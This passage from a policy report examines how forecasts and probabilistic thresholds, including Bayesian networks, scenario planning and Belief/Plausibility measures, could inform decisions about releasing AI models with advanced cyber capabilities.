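The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies must judge for themselves what counts as "significant" help to an attacker, and that nobody has settled how test results translate into risk. It adds that the frameworks contain little about highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. This gap could be serious, because the strongest states accounted for most of the baseline risk in the experts' answers to the worm survey.

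Several decisions in 2026 resembled the policies in the worm survey. Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos to vetted organisations through Project Glasswing. It later released Fable, a version with strong cyber safeguards, to the public, but suspended it for all users after the US government's order in June. The resemblance is not evidence that the survey's forecasts influenced these decisions.

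The survey's estimates do not apply directly to what Anthropic did, because Anthropic's early access covered far more organisations than the survey's head start, and the public release that followed had safeguards. FRI acknowledges that it is still hard to fit conditional forecasts about policies to decision-makers' needs. Researchers have to settle the details of a policy before they can ask about it, while companies and governments keep changing those details.

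Restricted access also has drawbacks that a forecast of attacks leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum points out that applicants can fake credentials or change employers, and that checking applicants by hand is slow. Smaller organisations may lack the staff to meet the requirements and so lose a useful defensive tool. If hospitals and water companies are among them, the harm includes attacks they could have prevented with it.

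Developers could also combine early access with payments to people who find flaws. Halstead and Righetti note that Apple, Google and Microsoft each spend tens of millions of dollars on such rewards. In the worked example, the model adds $750 million of expected damage over six months if the developer does nothing. An extra $60 million in rewards would pay for itself if it prevented 8% of that damage.

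Companies may be getting closer to using forecasting methods in their decisions. Righetti has since become the threat modelling lead at OpenAI, although that does not mean OpenAI now uses these methods to make decisions.

### Probabilistic limits for regulators

A regulator could set a limit on the probability of harm and require companies to show that their models stay below it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for estimating the probabilities but does not propose a limit.

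The argument begins with weaknesses in companies' existing thresholds. Most treat a model as either safe or dangerous, without allowing for uncertainty. They use words such as "meaningful" and "material", which have no agreed meaning, and often don't specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. Many frameworks also compare a new model with existing AI, so risk can grow gradually without any single release seeming important. For example, if each of ten successive models raises the risk by 10%, the risk ends up at 2.6 times its starting level.

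A few companies use numbers. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure. One of Meta's thresholds covers flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested a doubling of attackers' productivity as a threshold, but the company later dropped it. xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but does not give an acceptable probability for one.

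Jackson and colleagues suggest using Bayesian networks to connect evidence about a model to the probability of harm. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect variables that influence one another. Each variable has a set of possible states and a table of conditional probabilities. Researchers can estimate these probabilities from test results, records of past attacks and expert forecasts, then update every probability in the network when new evidence arrives.

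Their example is phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to get people to open harmful links or reveal passwords. Their diagram connects variables such as AI's skill with language and the quality of email filters to whether an employee opens a malicious email. They do not calculate a risk, but the smaller network below shows how the method works. Its probabilities are invented, except for the click rates.

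1. There is a 40% chance that a new AI model writes at an expert level.
2. A phishing email is convincing 80% of the time if the model writes at that level, and 30% of the time otherwise.
3. Filters let through 30% of convincing emails and 10% of unconvincing ones.
4. Employees click on 54% of the convincing emails that reach them and 12% of the others. These are the rates that Jackson and colleagues cite for a fully automated AI campaign and for traditional phishing.

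Combining these gives the chance that an employee clicks on any one email:

| What is known about the model | Email is convincing | Employee clicks |
|---|---|---|
| It does not write at an expert level | 30% | 5.7% |
| Nothing beyond the 40% estimate | 50% | 8.7% |
| It writes at an expert level | 80% | 13.2% |

If the regulator's limit were 10%, the model would be below it before testing and above it once a test found expert-level writing. The regulator could then try out possible responses in the network. If better filters let through only 10% of convincing emails, the chance of a click would fall from 13.2% to 4.6%. The regulator could also use the network to infer causes from outcomes. If an employee clicks, the probability that the model writes at an expert level rises from 40% to 61%.

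To help limit serious harm, the network would have to extend beyond the click to theft, disruption and financial loss, and each added step would need more evidence. As with the nine attack models, the result can be badly wrong if researchers leave out an important link.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn a model's test results into these probabilities. They recommend several checks, such as giving a network only the information available before a known incident and seeing whether it predicts what happened. One possible test case is an incident from early 2025, in which a criminal with limited skills used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. Researchers would also have to revise the network's structure regularly as attackers changed their methods.

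Other industries already use numerical limits. Aviation regulators, for example, aim to limit the probability of any system failure that would destroy an airliner to about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can support such a figure with tests of individual parts and long operating records. The evidence on cyberattacks is much weaker, partly because attackers look for whatever defenders have overlooked. Bayesian networks, which researchers have used to study ship collisions and chain reactions of accidents at chemical plants, may help with sparse data, but they cannot make up for missing information about attackers.

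A regulator would also have to decide whether to limit the total risk or only the risk that AI adds. The median superforecaster in the worm survey put the annual chance of a $10 billion worm at about 5% even without further AI progress, so AI companies could not meet a 1% limit on the total risk. A limit of one percentage point on the added risk would be more useful. Based on the superforecasters' median forecasts, releasing a model with Elite Exploit Uplift as open weights would add 10 points. Based on the experts' median forecasts, it would add 29. Either group's forecasts would therefore rule out the release under a one-point limit, but only the experts' would under a 20-point limit.

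Forecasts cannot determine what limit to set on risk. As Jackson and colleagues note, most people exposed to AI-enabled attacks did not choose the risk and have little influence over the companies that create it. A limit for each company might fail to protect the public. If five companies could each add one percentage point to the risk, the total increase could approach five points.

Existing laws allow probabilistic limits. Halstead and Righetti explain that California and New York require leading AI companies to publish and follow frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, while the EU requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test for and reduce systemic risks. A company could use conditional forecasts to help meet these duties, but it would not need them to follow a framework based on capabilities.

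### Planning for more than one future

Governments and companies that defend computer systems usually cannot control when a dangerous capability appears, but they can compare how well their plans would work with and without it.

Suppose a health service expects $40 million in annual losses from cyberattacks if AI improves slowly, and $200 million if Elite Exploit Uplift becomes widely available. It is considering better backups, which cost $5 million a year and prevent 15% of losses, and faster software updates, which cost $15 million and prevent 25%.

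| Measure | Net annual benefit with slow progress | Net annual benefit with the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Better backups | $1 million | $25 million |
| Faster updates | −$5 million | $35 million |

Backups are worth buying in either case, so the health service can justify them without a forecast of AI progress. Faster updates are worth their cost only if the chance of the capability is above 12.5%. If the service can afford only one measure, it should choose updates when that chance is above 37.5%. A planner who is sure the chance is between 40% and 80% can therefore choose updates without knowing the exact figure.

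The Frontier Model Forum recommends expert surveys, workshops and tabletop exercises for identifying severe attacks and the steps where AI would help most. These activities can reveal a missing defence even if nobody estimates a probability, but they don't establish how much to spend on it.

Scenario work can also include predictions that events could prove wrong. In a pre-mortem, planners imagine that a project has failed and work backwards to find the likely causes. Harvard's Belfer Center has built a pre-mortem on such predictions. For example, a cyber agency might imagine that a worm has shut down hospitals in 2028, and predict that at the end of 2027 more than half of hospitals will still be taking over a month to install critical updates. If the prediction is wrong, that route to disaster has become less likely. But a correct prediction would not prove that the worm was coming, because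 other events needed for the disaster might not happen.

### The case against a single probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues that a single probability is often a poor way to describe the risk of an AI catastrophe. His main concern is that one number combines randomness, such as the roll of a die, with ignorance, such as not knowing what is on its faces.

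Lohn imagines a six-sided die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. One side is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have a star, so its Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three unseen sides. Someone who assumes the unseen sides are like the visible ones would give a star a probability of 1/3.

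For an AI risk, an expert could divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is then C and Plausibility is C + I, while Lohn calculates the probability as

C / (C + N)

This formula doesn't account for ignorance, so different states of knowledge can produce the same probability. In the worked decision above, the developer gave a 30% chance that its model had the capability. The table applies Lohn's method to three developers who would all give 30%. The last two columns show the expected benefit of restricting the model if Belief or Plausibility replaces that 30%.

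| Evidence for | Evidence against | Unknown | Benefit using Belief | Benefit using Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 0% | $375 million | $375 million |
| 15% | 35% | 50% | $188 million | $813 million |
| 3% | 7% | 90% | $38 million | $1.16 billion |

The first developer has run every useful test and got mixed results, so waiting for more evidence would not help. The third has hardly tested the model. With a cost of $300 million, the third developer could easily change its decision after testing, so it has good reason to test the model before releasing it. The 30% figure alone would not show this difference.

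Ignorance could also explain some of the disagreement between experts. Lohn discusses the study of sceptical and concerned forecasters described earlier, who put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and 25% respectively. Both groups could in principle assign 0.05% to evidence for a catastrophe. The sceptics would assign 49.95% to evidence against it and 50% to ignorance, while the concerned group would assign 0.15% and 99.8%. They would then disagree about how much evidence there is against a catastrophe. Lohn does not claim that they believed this, and their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for one.

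### Combining uncertain experts

The method becomes harder to use when researchers combine several experts' answers. Lohn gives an example with two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the combined Belief rises to 32%. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, the experts partly conflict, and the amount of conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2, or 29%.

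Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the remaining figures, which gives 4.2% for both. The same pair of answers can lead to a combined Belief from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the researchers chose.

Dempster's rule can also go wrong when a catastrophe has a low base rate. Suppose two forecasters start with a 5% chance of a worm, and each finds separate evidence that raises the estimate to 15%. Together, the evidence should raise it to about 37%. If researchers treat each forecaster's remaining 85% as evidence against a worm, Dempster's rule gives only 3%, because it in effect compares each answer with 50% and so counts 15% as evidence against a worm. Asking forecasters how strong their evidence is would help avoid this mistake, but answers from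 the many existing surveys that asked only for probabilities cannot be reliably converted into measures of evidence strength.

Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. Respondents in the worm survey all read the same briefing, so combining their answers with either rule would count some evidence more than once. For experts who share evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives a result closer to an average.

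Lohn acknowledges that the different rules can produce strange and conflicting results, and that experts may be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility because they have had less practice with them. He also accepts that probability often suits ordinary cyber intrusions, which are common enough to provide statistics, unlike worms that cause $10 billion in damage.

### What explicit numbers can reveal

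Halstead and Righetti agree that numbers can make uncertain estimates seem more precise than they are, so they give wide intervals, state their assumptions and compare several methods. They still prefer rough numerical estimates to qualitative judgement alone, especially for decisions about reducing risk.

Numerical forecasts are useful partly because words can hide disagreements. Two advisers might both call a catastrophic worm "plausible" when one means a 2% chance and the other means 40%. If a safeguard is worth its cost only when the chance is above 10%, only the second adviser should recommend it. Wide intervals can also inform the decision. The choice is unclear if the interval is 2% to 40%, but every value in an interval of 15% to 40% supports the safeguard.

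This argument works well against relying on words, but less well against Lohn, who also wants numbers. He objects that turning an interval into a probability distribution often requires assumptions about its shape that the evidence does not support. The PERT distribution in the ransomware model is an example, since the expected damage depends on how much probability the distribution gives to extreme values.

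Conditional questions can provide some of what Lohn wants. A researcher could ask the developers in the table what probability they would give after a successful three-month trial and after an unsuccessful one. The first developer would hardly change the 30% estimate, while the third might move to 90% or 2%. Their answers would show how much each still had to learn, without requiring a new way of combining evidence.

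Lohn thinks policymakers should keep asking for probabilities, but should also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He reports that the researchers who studied sceptical and concerned forecasters have since called for giving more weight to alternative methods such as his.

A decision-maker still has to choose how to treat the unknown part. The second developer in the table could ignore it and use 30%, which makes the restriction worth $375 million, or split it equally between the two possibilities and use 40%, which makes the restriction worth $500 million. If the restriction costs $300 million, it is worthwhile either way, but at $400 million it is worthwhile only if the developer uses 40%.
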